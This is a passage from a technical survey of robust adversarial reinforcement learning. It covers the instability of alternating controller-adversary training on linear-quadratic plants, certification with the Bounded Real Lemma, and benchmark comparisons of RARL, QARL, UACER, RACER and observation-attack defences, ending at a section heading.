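Nobody knows the exact solutions to the tasks on which Tessler, Mankowitz, Li and their colleagues trained networks, so we can't tell how far the networks fell short. For linear plants with quadratic costs, however, a computer can calculate the controller with the best worst case. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used such plants to examine a popular scheme by Pinto and colleagues, in which a controller and an adversary take turns training. They found that the scheme can make a good controller unstable, even with exact gradients.

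### A game between two gains

The plant follows the equation

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + C w_t$$

where x is the state, u is the control and w is a disturbance that the adversary chooses. In general A, B and C are matrices, but in the examples below there is one state and they are single numbers. Each step costs

$$Q x_t^2 + R_u u_t^2 - R_w w_t^2$$

The controller minimizes the total, and the adversary maximizes it. The last term penalizes the adversary's disturbance, and this penalty replaces the hard boundary of an uncertainty set. There is no discount factor.

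Each side's best strategy is a fixed multiple of the state, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, and engineers call K and L gains. With both gains fixed, every step multiplies the state by f = A − BK − CL. If f lies between −1 and 1, the state shrinks towards zero and the pair of gains is stabilizing. Starting from x = 1, the total cost is then

$$J(K,L) = \frac{Q + R_u K^2 - R_w L^2}{1 - f^2}$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of gains where neither side can do better by changing only its own gain. Zhang, Hu and Başar note that under standard conditions every point where both gradients are zero is such an equilibrium, so poor local optima can't explain the failures below.

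### A stabilizing controller that loses the game

Their main example has A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = 1, Rᵤ = 1 and R_w = 2.0736. With no control or disturbance, the state grows 2.7-fold at every step. The gain K = −4.6 reduces the factor to 2.7 − 2.07 = 0.63, so it stabilizes the undisturbed plant.

The adversary needs L = 0.37 / 0.15 = 2.47 to raise the factor from 0.63 to 1. Its cost per step is then 2.0736 × 2.47² = 12.6 times x², while the controller's is 1 + 4.6² = 22.16 times x², so the adversary's net gain per step is 9.5 times x². As the factor approaches 1, the state shrinks more slowly and the adversary keeps gaining over more steps, so its total gain has no upper limit and no best L exists.

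The same result appears in the algebra. For a fixed K, the worst-case cost P from x = 1 must solve a Riccati equation:

$$P = Q + R_u K^2 + (A - BK)^2 \tilde P, \qquad \tilde P = \frac{R_w P}{R_w - C^2 P}$$

For K = −4.6 this becomes 0.0225P² − 1.749P + 45.95 = 0. Its discriminant, 3.06 − 4.14, is negative, so there is no real solution. When Zhang, Hu and Başar trained the adversary from L = 0 with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, L still went straight into the unstable region, so large steps were not the cause.

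The gain K = −6.6 gives a factor of −0.27. The adversary now needs a gain of size 4.87 to push the factor to −1. Its penalty would then be 49.1, which exceeds the controller cost of 44.56, so it no longer benefits from destabilizing the plant. Its best reply is L = −2.56, and the worst-case cost is 54.1.

Zhang, Hu and Başar call the requirement that separates these two gains the robust stability condition. K must stabilize the undisturbed plant, and the Riccati equation must have a nonnegative solution P with R_w − C²P above 0. The condition is equivalent to a limit on the H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which the controlled plant amplifies a disturbance. The size of a signal here is the square root of its summed squares, with weights from the cost. For the one-state plant the norm is

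$$\|T(K)\|_\infty = \frac{|C|\,\sqrt{Q + R_u K^2}}{\sqrt{R_w}\,\big(1 - |A - BK|\big)}$$

and K is robustly stable exactly when this number is below 1. H-infinity control is the branch of control theory that designs controllers to keep it small.

| Gain K | Factor without disturbance | Cost without disturbance | H-infinity norm | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 36.7 | 1.33 | Unlimited |
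| −5.20, best without an adversary | 0.36 | 32.2 | 0.86 | 35.5 |
| −5.50, Nash equilibrium | 0.23 | 32.9 | 0.75 | 34.0 |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 48.1 | 0.95 | 54.1 |

In tests on the undisturbed plant, K = −4.6 would look better than K = −6.6 because its cost is about a quarter lower. Both gains stabilize that plant, as does any gain between −8.22 and −3.78, but only K = −6.6 is in the robustly stable range, which runs from about −6.66 to −4.95.

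The equilibrium gain has a 2% higher cost than the ordinary optimum when nothing disturbs the plant, and a 4% lower cost in the worst case. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) bound the extra nominal cost of robust control for linear plants whose disturbances are partly random and partly adversarial. Their upper bound is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the amplification that the design tolerates, so doubling that amplification cuts the bound to a sixteenth. The bound is also smaller for plants that are easy to steer in every direction. They compute the robust controller from a Riccati equation and a one-dimensional search, without any training.

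A low H-infinity norm also protects against errors in the plant model. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) makes this connection through the small-gain theorem. If the controlled plant amplifies signals by a factor of less than 1, then feeding its output back through a model error that amplifies by at most 1 can't destabilize it. For K = −6.6, this covers any constant A between about 2.0 and 3.4. The theorem guarantees stability for all these plants, but it doesn't give the controller's return on them.

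### Why exact best replies fail

Starting from a robustly stable gain and training each side properly before switching to the other can still fail. Zhang, Hu and Başar started from K = −6.6, with 100 updates per turn. The adversary converged to its best reply, L = −2.56. When they then froze the adversary and trained the controller, K moved toward the unstable region even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

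The formula for the total cost explains why. The frozen adversary always plays w = 2.56x, and the formula subtracts 13.6x² for this input at each step, so the controller's net cost per step is (K² − 12.6)x². Once K is smaller than 3.55 in size, this cost is negative, and the controller lowers its total cost by keeping the state large. On a real plant, a large state would bring no such reduction. Against this adversary, the state is multiplied by 2.316 + 0.45K at each step. This factor reaches 1 at K = −2.92, where the net cost is about −4x² per step. As K rises towards that value, the total cost falls from 54.1 at K = −6.6 to 12.5 at −5, 4.6 at −4 and −53.7 at −3, and it has no lower limit.

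This incentive comes from penalising the adversary for acting. Tessler and colleagues limit how often or how strongly their adversary acts, so their controller has no such penalty to gain from. But the broader problem, that the best reply to a fixed opponent may be a bad policy, also appears in their blending game, where exact best replies without randomising never converge.

### A loop inside a loop

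Zhang, Hu and Başar replace the alternation with a double loop. The inner loop holds K fixed and trains the adversary until it reaches its best reply L(K), starting from any stabilizing L, such as 0. The outer loop then takes a single step on K. Both loops use the natural policy gradient, which divides the ordinary gradient by a measure Σ of how much the state moves:

$$K' = K - \eta\, \nabla_K J\big(K, L(K)\big)\, \Sigma^{-1}, \qquad \eta \le \frac{1}{2\,\|R_u + B^\top \tilde P B\|}$$

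They prove that if K is robustly stable and the step size η meets this limit, K′ is robustly stable too. They also prove that if the starting K is robustly stable and η is set by the limit at that K, K converges to the equilibrium gain, and the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of outer steps.

At K = −6.6, P̃ is 131 and the limit on η is 0.018. If every round uses the largest step allowed at the current gain, K goes from −6.6 to −5.782, then −5.517, then −5.496, and the worst-case cost falls from 54.1 to 35.0 and then to 34.0. Three rounds are enough to match the exact answer to three decimal places.

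In the one-state plant, the largest step preserves robust stability because it moves K to the value that minimises RᵤK² + (A − BK)²P̃. With the old P̃, the right-hand side of the Riccati equation is therefore at most the old P. The old P is then an upper limit on the new gain's worst-case cost, so the adversary can't benefit from destabilizing the plant. A smaller step in the same direction also lowers the expression, so the same argument applies.

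The argument needs an initial P, so the first controller must already be robustly stable. At K = −4.6, the inner loop has no solution and the outer gradient doesn't exist. Even from a robustly stable start, lowering the cost doesn't by itself keep K inside the robust range. In the ordinary problem without an adversary, the cost rises to infinity as K approaches the edge of stability, which creates a barrier that a method that keeps lowering the cost can't cross. With an adversary, the worst-case cost is only about 65 at the edge near K = −6.66 and infinite just beyond. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, identify the lack of a barrier as the main difficulty in proving that robust training is safe.

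Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, update the adversary in the outer loop and find the controller's best response in the inner loop. Their method also depends on its starting point, because the adversary's initial policy L must make a Riccati equation solvable. They call finding such an L "generally nontrivial", although L = 0 works under an extra condition.

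Zhang, Hu and Başar report that simpler schedules, with one adversary step per controller step or even simultaneous steps, also succeeded in most cases where the starting point was robustly stable. Some runs with several adversary steps per controller step failed from such a starting point, while some runs from other starting points succeeded. They have no theorem for these variants.

To find a suitable starting gain, they lower the H-infinity norm directly, estimating its slope from the norm at two nearby gains. Starting from K = −4.6 with their step size of 0.007, it should take about 55 steps to bring the norm below 1, based on the formula for the norm. After this preparation, the schedule with one step per side converged quickly. They did not prove that the preparation works and left that to future research. Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with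 Convex Liftings*, have since proved such a result for a different algorithm that also uses only evaluations of the norm. With high probability, the algorithm comes within ε of the lowest achievable norm and every gain it tries is stabilizing. The number of evaluations grows as the number of entries in K divided by ε³, up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε takes about eight times as many.

### Checking a gain without its training history

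The Bounded Real Lemma, a standard result in control theory, provides a certificate for a single gain. It says that K is robustly stable exactly when some positive P satisfies the following inequality for every state x and disturbance w that are not both zero:

$$P\,x_{\text{next}}^2 + Q x^2 + R_u u^2 - R_w w^2 < P x^2$$

Adding the inequality over all steps cancels the intermediate terms and leaves a guarantee about the whole run:

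$$\sum_t \big(Q x_t^2 + R_u u_t^2\big) \le P x_0^2 + R_w \sum_t w_t^2$$

For K = −6.6, P = 60 passes, as does any value between 54.1 and 75.9. The controller's cost is therefore at most 60 times the square of the starting state plus 2.07 times the sum of the squared disturbances. This bound holds for every disturbance sequence, including one that depends nonlinearly on the state. For K = −4.6, no value of P passes.

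The derivation is the lower-bound test from the finite-state theory with costs in place of rewards. In several dimensions P is a matrix, and the inequality becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} Q + K^\top R_u K + (A-BK)^\top P (A-BK) - P & (A-BK)^\top P C \\ C^\top P (A-BK) & C^\top P C - R_w \end{bmatrix} \prec 0$$

where ≺ 0 means that the matrix is negative definite. With K fixed, every entry is linear in P, so the search for P is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which reliable solvers exist. The finite-state test could reject a value function that was in fact a valid bound, but here the absence of any P proves that K isn't robustly stable.

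The check covers a continuous range of states without listing them, but it grows with the plant's state dimension. For 386 dimensions, the matrix P has 74,691 independent entries. Zhang, Hu and Başar point to an efficient bisection method that computes the H-infinity norm directly. Both methods require the matrices A, B and C. The norm can also be estimated from data, but estimation error then affects the result.

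The lemma applies even to a gain from a failed run. In the run with full best replies, K passes through the whole robustly stable range above −6.6 before reaching unstable values. If an engineer happened to save K at −5.50, it would be the optimal controller, and the lemma would certify it.

### When every update contains an error

The proofs so far assume exact gradients, but learning from data introduces an error at every update, and these errors might accumulate. Pang and Jiang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study this for policy iteration without an adversary. Each round of policy iteration computes the cost of the current gain, then switches to the best gain according to that cost. Near the optimum, a round without error multiplies the distance to the optimal cost by at most some σ below 1. As in approximate value iteration, the effect of the initial gain fades, and errors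 of at most e per round add up to no more than e/(1 − σ). Pang and Jiang extend the result to any stabilizing initial gain, provided the errors stay below a threshold that depends on that gain and the desired accuracy. The theorem shows that such a threshold exists but does not give its value.

Cui and colleagues prove similar results with the adversary included. The outer step of their double loop is the largest step used in the example above, and they show that the distance to the optimal worst-case cost shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. This is faster than the rate that Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) prove, which a NeurIPS reviewer criticized as slow.

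A practical inner loop stops before it reaches the exact best reply, and Cui and colleagues warn that the resulting error could move K out of the robustly stable set. They prove that this doesn't happen if the inner loop runs long enough, and that the required number of inner steps doesn't grow as training continues. In the one-state plant, even if the inner loop stops at L = 0, before the adversary has learned anything, the first outer step moves K from −6.6 to −5.72, which is well inside the set.

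The data-driven version collects all its data with a fixed exploratory policy, so the controllers being trained never act on the plant. It finds a first controller by estimating A, B and the disturbance matrix from the same data.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, a method that only samples trajectories can solve the robust problem with a finite number of samples. The earlier proof for exact gradients let K come arbitrarily close to the edge of the robust set, where any sampling error could push it outside. They prove that K stays at least a minimum distance from the edge throughout training. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* (2021) studies the convergence of an actor-critic method for the linear-quadratic game, which brings the theory closer to the algorithms used with neural networks.

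Most of these results assume that the controller receives the whole state as input. The EXL-50U network doesn't receive all of it, so its task corresponds to the harder output-feedback problem. *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth $H_\infty$ Output-Feedback Policy Search* (2026) gives convergence rates for that problem, again with linear plants and linear controllers.

### From gains to neural policies

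The NeurIPS reviewers objected that plants that are linear everywhere are rare in practice, and that an engineer who knows A, B and C can compute a robust controller by classical methods. That is a good reason not to use adversarial training on such plants, but their simplicity makes the failures informative. Anyone who claims that alternating adversarial training preserves stability in general has to explain the runs that began at K = −4.6 and K = −6.6. Inaccurate gradients, large steps and short turns don't explain them, because the runs used exact gradients and tiny steps, and longer turns made the second failure worse.

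The counterexamples don't show that a particular neural run will fail. Robot simulators usually limit the size of actions and the length of episodes, which keeps the return finite even if the policy is unstable and makes instability harder to notice. A bound on the discounted return doesn't prove stability either. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026) point out in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* that the discounted cost of a linear controller is finite whenever γf² is below 1. At γ = 0.99 this allows f up to 1.005, so the state can grow about twelvefold over 500 steps, the episode length used for EXL-50U.

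Some evidence suggests that neural training runs into the same difficulty. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) observes that on plants that are hard to stabilize, a strong adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, and that an adversary that is too strong can make the final policy less robust. The linear results suggest checking the first controller against a worst-case disturbance before adversarial training begins.

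The positive theorems are much harder to transfer because each uses the fact that a single matrix P gives the worst-case cost at every state. This is generally false for a nonlinear plant or a neural controller. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe prove one of the few convergence results for a network trained by gradient steps on its weights. Their plant has one state and no adversary, the gradients are exact, and the network adds a correction to a linear controller that already stabilizes the plant. If the network is wide enough and the steps are small enough, then with high probability every controller during training is stable and the cost converges to the optimum.

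Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units without bias terms. However many units it has, its output is one multiple of x for positive states and another for negative states, so the controller has just two gains. The Bounded Real Lemma still applies if one P works for both. In the example plant, gains of −5.50 for states of one sign and −6.6 for the other satisfy the lemma with P = 60. A network with bias terms and several layers, like the one on EXL-50U, can have a different slope in each of very many regions. Its output also need not be proportional to the state within a region, and a real plasma need not respond linearly, so checking a few gains is no longer enough to determine whether the controller is stable.

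## Tests of trained neural policies in simulation and on hardware

The Bounded Real Lemma can determine whether a linear gain meets a given robustness bound. Most papers on robust deep reinforcement learning have no comparable check for their networks, so they report the trained policy's return under difficult conditions. These tests give only an upper bound on the robust value, so they can refute a claimed worst-case return but can't confirm it.

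### What 100 good episodes show

Suppose an engineer draws 100 plasmas at random from the hypothetical set, in which the instability grows up to 20% faster or slower than in the nominal model. The controller runs once on each and never loses the plasma. If its failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

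The failure rate is an average over plasmas drawn in this way. Suppose the controller fails whenever the instability grows more than 19.5% faster than in the nominal model. If all growth rates in the set are equally likely, such plasmas make up 1.25% of the draws, and 100 episodes have a 28% chance of missing them all. The controller's robust value is still no higher than its return on these plasmas. Failures can be much harder to find when several quantities are uncertain. If the controller fails only when five independent quantities are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, the failure occurs in one random episode in 100,000 on average.

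An attack is a deliberate search for harmful conditions, and it usually finds them faster than random draws do. When an attack finds nothing, either the policy is robust or the search was poor, and the engineer can't tell which from the result alone.

### An adversary that pushes the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, the alternating scheme that Zhang, Hu and Başar later examined on linear plants. RARL is based on the idea that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force on the robot.

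A block on a smooth floor shows when an adversary's forces can imitate a change in mass. A force F gives a block of mass m an acceleration of F/m. If the real block is 20% heavier, its acceleration is F/(1.2m), the same as if the original block were pushed back with a force of F/6. An adversary that can push with F/6 can imitate the heavier block, but if the robot's motors push with more than six times the adversary's maximum force, the adversary can't. An adversary that pushes only on the feet also can't reproduce all the effects of a heavier torso. Training against forces may well help a policy handle altered masses, but it doesn't cover them exactly.

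Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks in MuJoCo. The adversary pushed on the pendulum, the swimmer's centre, the hopper's foot, the walker's feet, and the half-cheetah's torso and feet. They trained both the policy and the adversary with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits how far one update can move the policy. The baseline used TRPO without an adversary. They trained 50 policies per task with each method, far more than most later studies did.

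Without any disturbance, RARL had a higher average return than TRPO on the four harder tasks. The comparison is less favourable to RARL when it uses only the best policy from each method.

| Task | Best TRPO policy | Best RARL policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 | +7% |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 | +8% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1% |
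| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 | −1% |

On Swimmer and Hopper, the adversary did not improve the best run, so the higher average must come from the weaker runs. On these two tasks, training with the adversary therefore helps somebody who can train only one policy, but not somebody who trains 50 and keeps the best, at least while nothing disturbs the robot.

Pinto and colleagues then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies held up better than the plain ones. Pinto and colleagues attribute this to the RARL policies having trained against similar adversaries. The new adversary had the advantage that its target no longer adapted, but it used the same kind of force as the training adversaries, which the plain policies had never encountered.

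A harder test of the idea changed the mass and friction, which had stayed fixed in training. RARL again did better, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah it kept its lead for most combinations of the two. The block example explains why this could happen, but it doesn't guarantee the same result for masses and frictions between the tested values or beyond them.

### Fifteen tasks against a plain baseline

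RARL's adversary can become so strong early in training that the controller never learns the task. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, start with an adversary that acts almost at random and make it more purposeful as the controller improves. Their method, QARL, sets the probability of each adversarial action according to the return J that it leaves the controller:

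$$\nu(a) \propto \exp(-J(a)/\alpha)$$

Suppose one push leaves the controller with a return of 10 and another leaves it with 12. The adversary chooses the more harmful push 55% of the time at α = 10 and 98% of the time at α = 0.5. QARL lowers α step by step, as long as the controller's estimated return stays above a set minimum.

Reddi and colleagues compared five adversarial methods with plain SAC on 15 MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs each. MixedNE-LD adds noise to the gradient steps to escape poor solutions. CAT raises the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule, and Force Curriculum raises it according to the controller's progress.

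| Method | Performance against plain SAC | Robustness against plain SAC |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Robust training thus doesn't consistently beat plain training. Four of the five methods improved robustness, but only QARL also improved performance. Reddi and colleagues attribute the losses in performance to strong adversarial forces that hinder learning. They call these losses in nominal performance, although their performance plots show returns against an adversary trained on the frozen policy.

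The robustness column reports the average return over altered masses, frictions and similar properties, with no adversary present, so it also differs from the robust value. Suppose one policy earns 800 in 24 test conditions and 0 in a 25th, while another earns 700 in all 25. The first has the higher average, 768, but its worst case is 0. A method can therefore raise its robustness score by nearly half while its worst case stays the same or gets worse.

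QARL's most impressive result is in a maze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal while an adversary blows wind at it. The QARL policy learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others. It withstood winds four times as strong as those in training, while the RARL policy failed to solve the task. QARL's training objective did not guarantee that the policy would withstand winds beyond the training range.

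### Recent gains and a missing comparison

Two newer methods from the same group at Tsinghua University build on QARL. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces SAC's usual pair of critics with five and adds a bonus for disagreement to their average. The bonus, which shrinks during training, makes the value estimates optimistic, whereas a robust Bellman update makes them pessimistic. In the paper's experiments, the optimistic version did better than three pessimistic ones. Optimism may be better for training, but a critic with such a bonus is a poor candidate for a lower bound on the return.

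*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the adversary's goal. Its method, RACER, penalises the adversary when the robot is already close to falling, for example when the walker's torso drops below a height of 1.2. The adversary therefore pushes less where a further push would only end the episode. RACER also penalises disagreement between the two critics.

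Each study used four tasks and five runs per method. Both studies trained policies while an adversary applied forces to the robot, then tested the frozen policies in two ways: with altered physical properties and no adversary, and against a newly trained adversary. The table shows the results of the second test on the two tasks that both studies used. The plain SAC figures come from the RACER study, which trained SAC without an adversary.

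| Method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC, no attack | 260.9 ± 55.8 | 275.0 ± 62.0 |
| RARL | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 268.1 ± 52.0 |
| QARL | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 292.9 ± 42.1 |
| UACER | 342.0 ± 8.5 | 312.6 ± 30.4 |
| RACER | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 310.1 ± 27.0 |

The UACER and RACER papers report identical figures for RARL and QARL, down to the third decimal place. The papers therefore share baseline results and can't count as independent confirmations that these older methods do worse. The UACER paper labels the spreads of these figures as standard errors, but the RACER paper labels the same spreads as standard deviations.

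If the reported spreads are standard deviations, UACER's lead over QARL on Walker-Run is about four standard errors, which is strong evidence, but if the spreads are themselves standard errors, the lead is less than two. On Hopper-Hop, a harder task, UACER scored 97 and the best older method scored 15, which is a clear gain on either reading. RACER's lead over QARL is at most 1.6 standard errors on any of its four tasks, even if the spreads are standard deviations. RACER also scored lower than UACER on Walker-Run, but the RACER study does not include UACER in its comparison.

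Neither study shows how much the new adversary would reduce plain SAC's return. The UACER paper omits SAC from the attack results because SAC has no adversarial component. But training an adversary requires only a frozen policy, and Pinto and colleagues attacked their plain baseline this way. On all four tasks, RACER under attack scored at least as high as SAC did without an attack. This is evidence in RACER's favor, but the differences are small compared with the spread.

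On Cartpole-Balance, the attack seems to have been weak. Plain SAC scored 498.5 without an adversary, and RACER scored 498.5 with one, in episodes of 500 steps. The scores of RARL and QARL also barely dropped. The adversary could push the pole with a force of at most 0.005, so the test may have been too easy to tell these policies apart. MixedNE-LD and CAT scored only 238 and 301, but their adversaries use the controller's actions instead of outside forces, so the attacks aren't comparable.

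Another reason for caution is that RACER's average robustness did not change steadily with the coefficient on critic disagreement. At 0.0001, the value RACER uses, it was higher than without the penalty on all four tasks. At 0.001 it was lower on all four, and at 0.01 it was higher again. Wu and colleagues interpret this as showing that the coefficient needs a moderate value. With five runs and spreads this large, the pattern could also be noise.

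Even so, robust training raises measured performance too often to be chance. RARL improved it over 50 runs per task, QARL across 15 tasks, and the action-robust and three-simulator methods of Tessler, Mankowitz and their colleagues in most of their tests. An engineer choosing between two controllers has good reason to prefer the one with the higher return under altered physics, even without a theorem. RACER also suggests that training against a milder adversary can produce a policy that does better against a harsher one. If that holds up, the training method that follows the max-min objective most closely may not produce the policy with the best measured worst case.

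### Attacks on what the policy observes

Forces and altered masses do not falsify the policy's observations. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues defined a state-adversarial MDP to study false observations. In this model, an adversary may replace the true state s with any reading from a set B(s) before the policy chooses its action.

For a fixed policy, the theory resembles that of ordinary robust Markov decision processes. The return under the worst adversary is the fixed point of a contraction, so a computer can find it exactly in a small model. Choosing the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, each with one action that earns 1 and another that earns 0. The ordinary optimal policy earns 1 at every step, but an adversary that swaps the state readings can make it choose the wrong action every time. A policy that picks either action with equal probability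 earns 0.5 per step on average, whatever the adversary shows it. They also prove that sometimes no single policy is best in every state, because doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another.

Their training method comes from a bound on how much an attack can cost. It uses the total variation distance D, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of actions:

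$$\text{loss} \le 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] R_{\max}\ \max_{s}\ \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

An attack can do little harm if the policy behaves almost the same whether it receives the true state or any other reading the attacker is allowed to substitute. The bound on the lost return is the largest distance between the policy's action distributions in these two cases, multiplied by a constant. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, that constant is 19,802, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 out of a possible return of 100 would require a distance of no more than about 0.0005 at every state.

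The training penalty follows the bound loosely. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues penalise the change in the policy's average action between the true state and the worst allowed reading, summed over the states in the training data. They say they replaced the bound's maximum over all states with this sum because it is more practical. The penalty can therefore be low even if the distance is large at a state that training never visited, as with the average errors in Q-learning.

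They tested the method on ten environments, with PPO, DDPG and DQN, and report much better returns under strong attacks. In some environments the return without attacks improved too. This was a clear advance on earlier attempts, one of which had raised the score under attack in the Atari game Pong from −21, the lowest possible, to only −5, where the highest possible is +21.

Zhang and colleagues also introduced two stronger attacks. Earlier attacks often used the agent's own critic to find harmful readings. If the critic is wrong about those readings, it misdirects the search, and the policy looks robust because of the critic's error. The new attacks don't use that critic, and one of them looks for the reading that changes the policy's action most.

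### Thousands of attackers per policy

Attack quality is still a problem in these tests. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studies attackers that are themselves trained policies, and finds that the settings that make an attacker strong against one agent often make it ineffective against another. A researcher who tunes a few attackers on an old method and reuses them on a new one may therefore report an improvement that would disappear with a better search for attackers. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, compared with between 30 and 200 in earlier studies.

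Searching over so many attackers also introduces a small error in the other direction. Each attacker's result is an average over a limited number of episodes, so it is noisy. If all 2,328 attackers were equally harmful, with independent Gaussian noise, the lowest result would on average be about 3.5 standard errors below the true return. Rerunning the attacker with the lowest result on fresh episodes removes this bias. The new result is an upper bound on the robust value, apart from ordinary sampling error.

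The training method Advis estimates the return under attack in three steps, using episodes that PPO has already collected rather than running an attacker.

1. A program computes limits on the network's output over all allowed readings of each state.
2. From these limits it finds the lowest probability that an attack could give to each action that turned out well, and the highest for each action that turned out badly.
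3. It divides each such probability by the original one, multiplies the ratios along the episode, and weights the episode's return by the product.

The products can become very small or very large. A 100-step episode gets a weight of 0.006 if every ratio is 0.95, and 131 if every ratio is 1.05. Andam and colleagues therefore use shorter stretches of each episode and enlarge the attack gradually during training.

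The estimate is a training signal, not a bound. The second step picks a separate worst case for each action, so the resulting probabilities may not add up to 1, and there may be no single false reading that produces them all. Advis also learns from sampled episodes, so a harmful state that never occurred in them has no effect on what it learns.

Andam and colleagues report that Advis had the best worst-case returns among the methods they compared on MuJoCo tasks. They left out one recent method because it had not converged after 2 million steps. Advis is trained without a learned attacker, so its results don't depend on training against the same attacker used in the test. The evaluation is a much harder test than one with a few dozen attackers, so passing it deserves more credit, but it covers only false readings within the chosen limits.

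### Blur, brightness and rotation

Policies that resist small changes to each pixel can fail when the whole image changes slightly. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested this on Atari games, comparing plain double Q-learning with two robust methods, RADIAL and SA-DDQN (the Q-learning version of Zhang and colleagues' method). The image changes used no knowledge of the policy, so these attackers were weaker than those the robust methods were designed to resist.

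The table gives the share of the score that each policy lost on the game BankHeist, averaged over ten runs.

| Change to the image | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 88% | 96% | 97% |
| Compression artefacts | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Change of perspective | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blur | 0.3% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Rotation by 1.4 degrees | 100% | 99% | 100% |
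| Shift by one pixel each way | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Nearly every policy lost most of its score under nearly every change. Robust training gave no protection against a rotation that a human player would barely notice. But these figures don't support Korkmaz's stronger claim that plain training produces more robust policies. The one large difference, for blur, favours SA-DDQN. The changes were also the same sizes Korkmaz had used against the plain policies, which left little score to compare.

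The evidence for the stronger claim comes from tests that varied the size of the changes. Across a wide range of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression levels, the plain policies kept more of their score than the robust ones. Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 levels made the robust policy's score collapse but hardly affected the plain policy's. Tests that use only small pixel attacks would not reveal this serious weakness.

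This result doesn't contradict a correct certificate, though, because a proof for the limit of 1 level that Li and colleagues used in their Atari tests wouldn't cover adding 3.1 levels to every pixel. Surprisingly, robust training seems to have made the policies worse under that change.

Korkmaz suggests that training against adversarial changes may leave a network more exposed to changes in brightness and contrast, because adversarial changes mostly add fine detail to an image while brightness and contrast affect its broad features. The measurements show that the disturbances differ in this way, but not whether training causes the weakness. Training a network against broad changes and checking whether it becomes weaker against fine ones would help answer that question.

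Testing only with random noise can make a vulnerable policy look nearly immune. Korkmaz, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a plain policy to compute harmful changes, then applied them to a separate SA-DDQN policy. On Pong, the changes eliminated the SA-DDQN policy's entire score, while Gaussian noise reduced it by only 2%. On BankHeist the losses were 76% and 6%. Korkmaz doesn't give the size of the changes there, so we can't tell whether they fell within the limits that SA-DDQN had trained for.

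### What a real machine adds

Every result so far depends on a simulator, but a hardware test uses the real plant, which includes whatever the simulator left out. Every discharge on EXL-50U includes the true combination of the power supply's gain and bias, the sensor noise and the delay, so nobody has to guess a set that contains them. The TurtleBot test of Zhou and colleagues has the same strength on a smaller scale.

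The disruption record of Xing and colleagues can be used to estimate how many discharges a test would need. By their count, vertical displacement disrupted about 29% of the discharges in the series. If discharges are independent and similar, and a new controller does not change that rate, the probability of nine in a row without such a disruption is less than 5%, so nine would be reasonable evidence of an improvement. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 discharges without such a disruption, more than the whole series.

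The assumption that discharges are similar is doubtful, since operators change the plasma's shape and current from one experiment to the next. Three hundred quiet discharges at low current would be weak evidence that the first one at high current will also be quiet. Xing and colleagues left robust design for later work, so their controller has no guarantee for a range of plasmas.

An engineer also cannot make up for this by searching for the worst disturbance on the machine itself. A successful search makes the controller lose the plasma, possibly many times, and each loss puts loads on the vessel. The search has to run in a simulator, where failures do no damage but the model may be wrong.

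## Guarantees computed on the finished network

Programs can compute certificates from a network's frozen weights, regardless of the training objective or where training stopped. A certificate's usefulness depends on which disturbances the set contains and which model of the plant the program uses.

### Limits on a network's output

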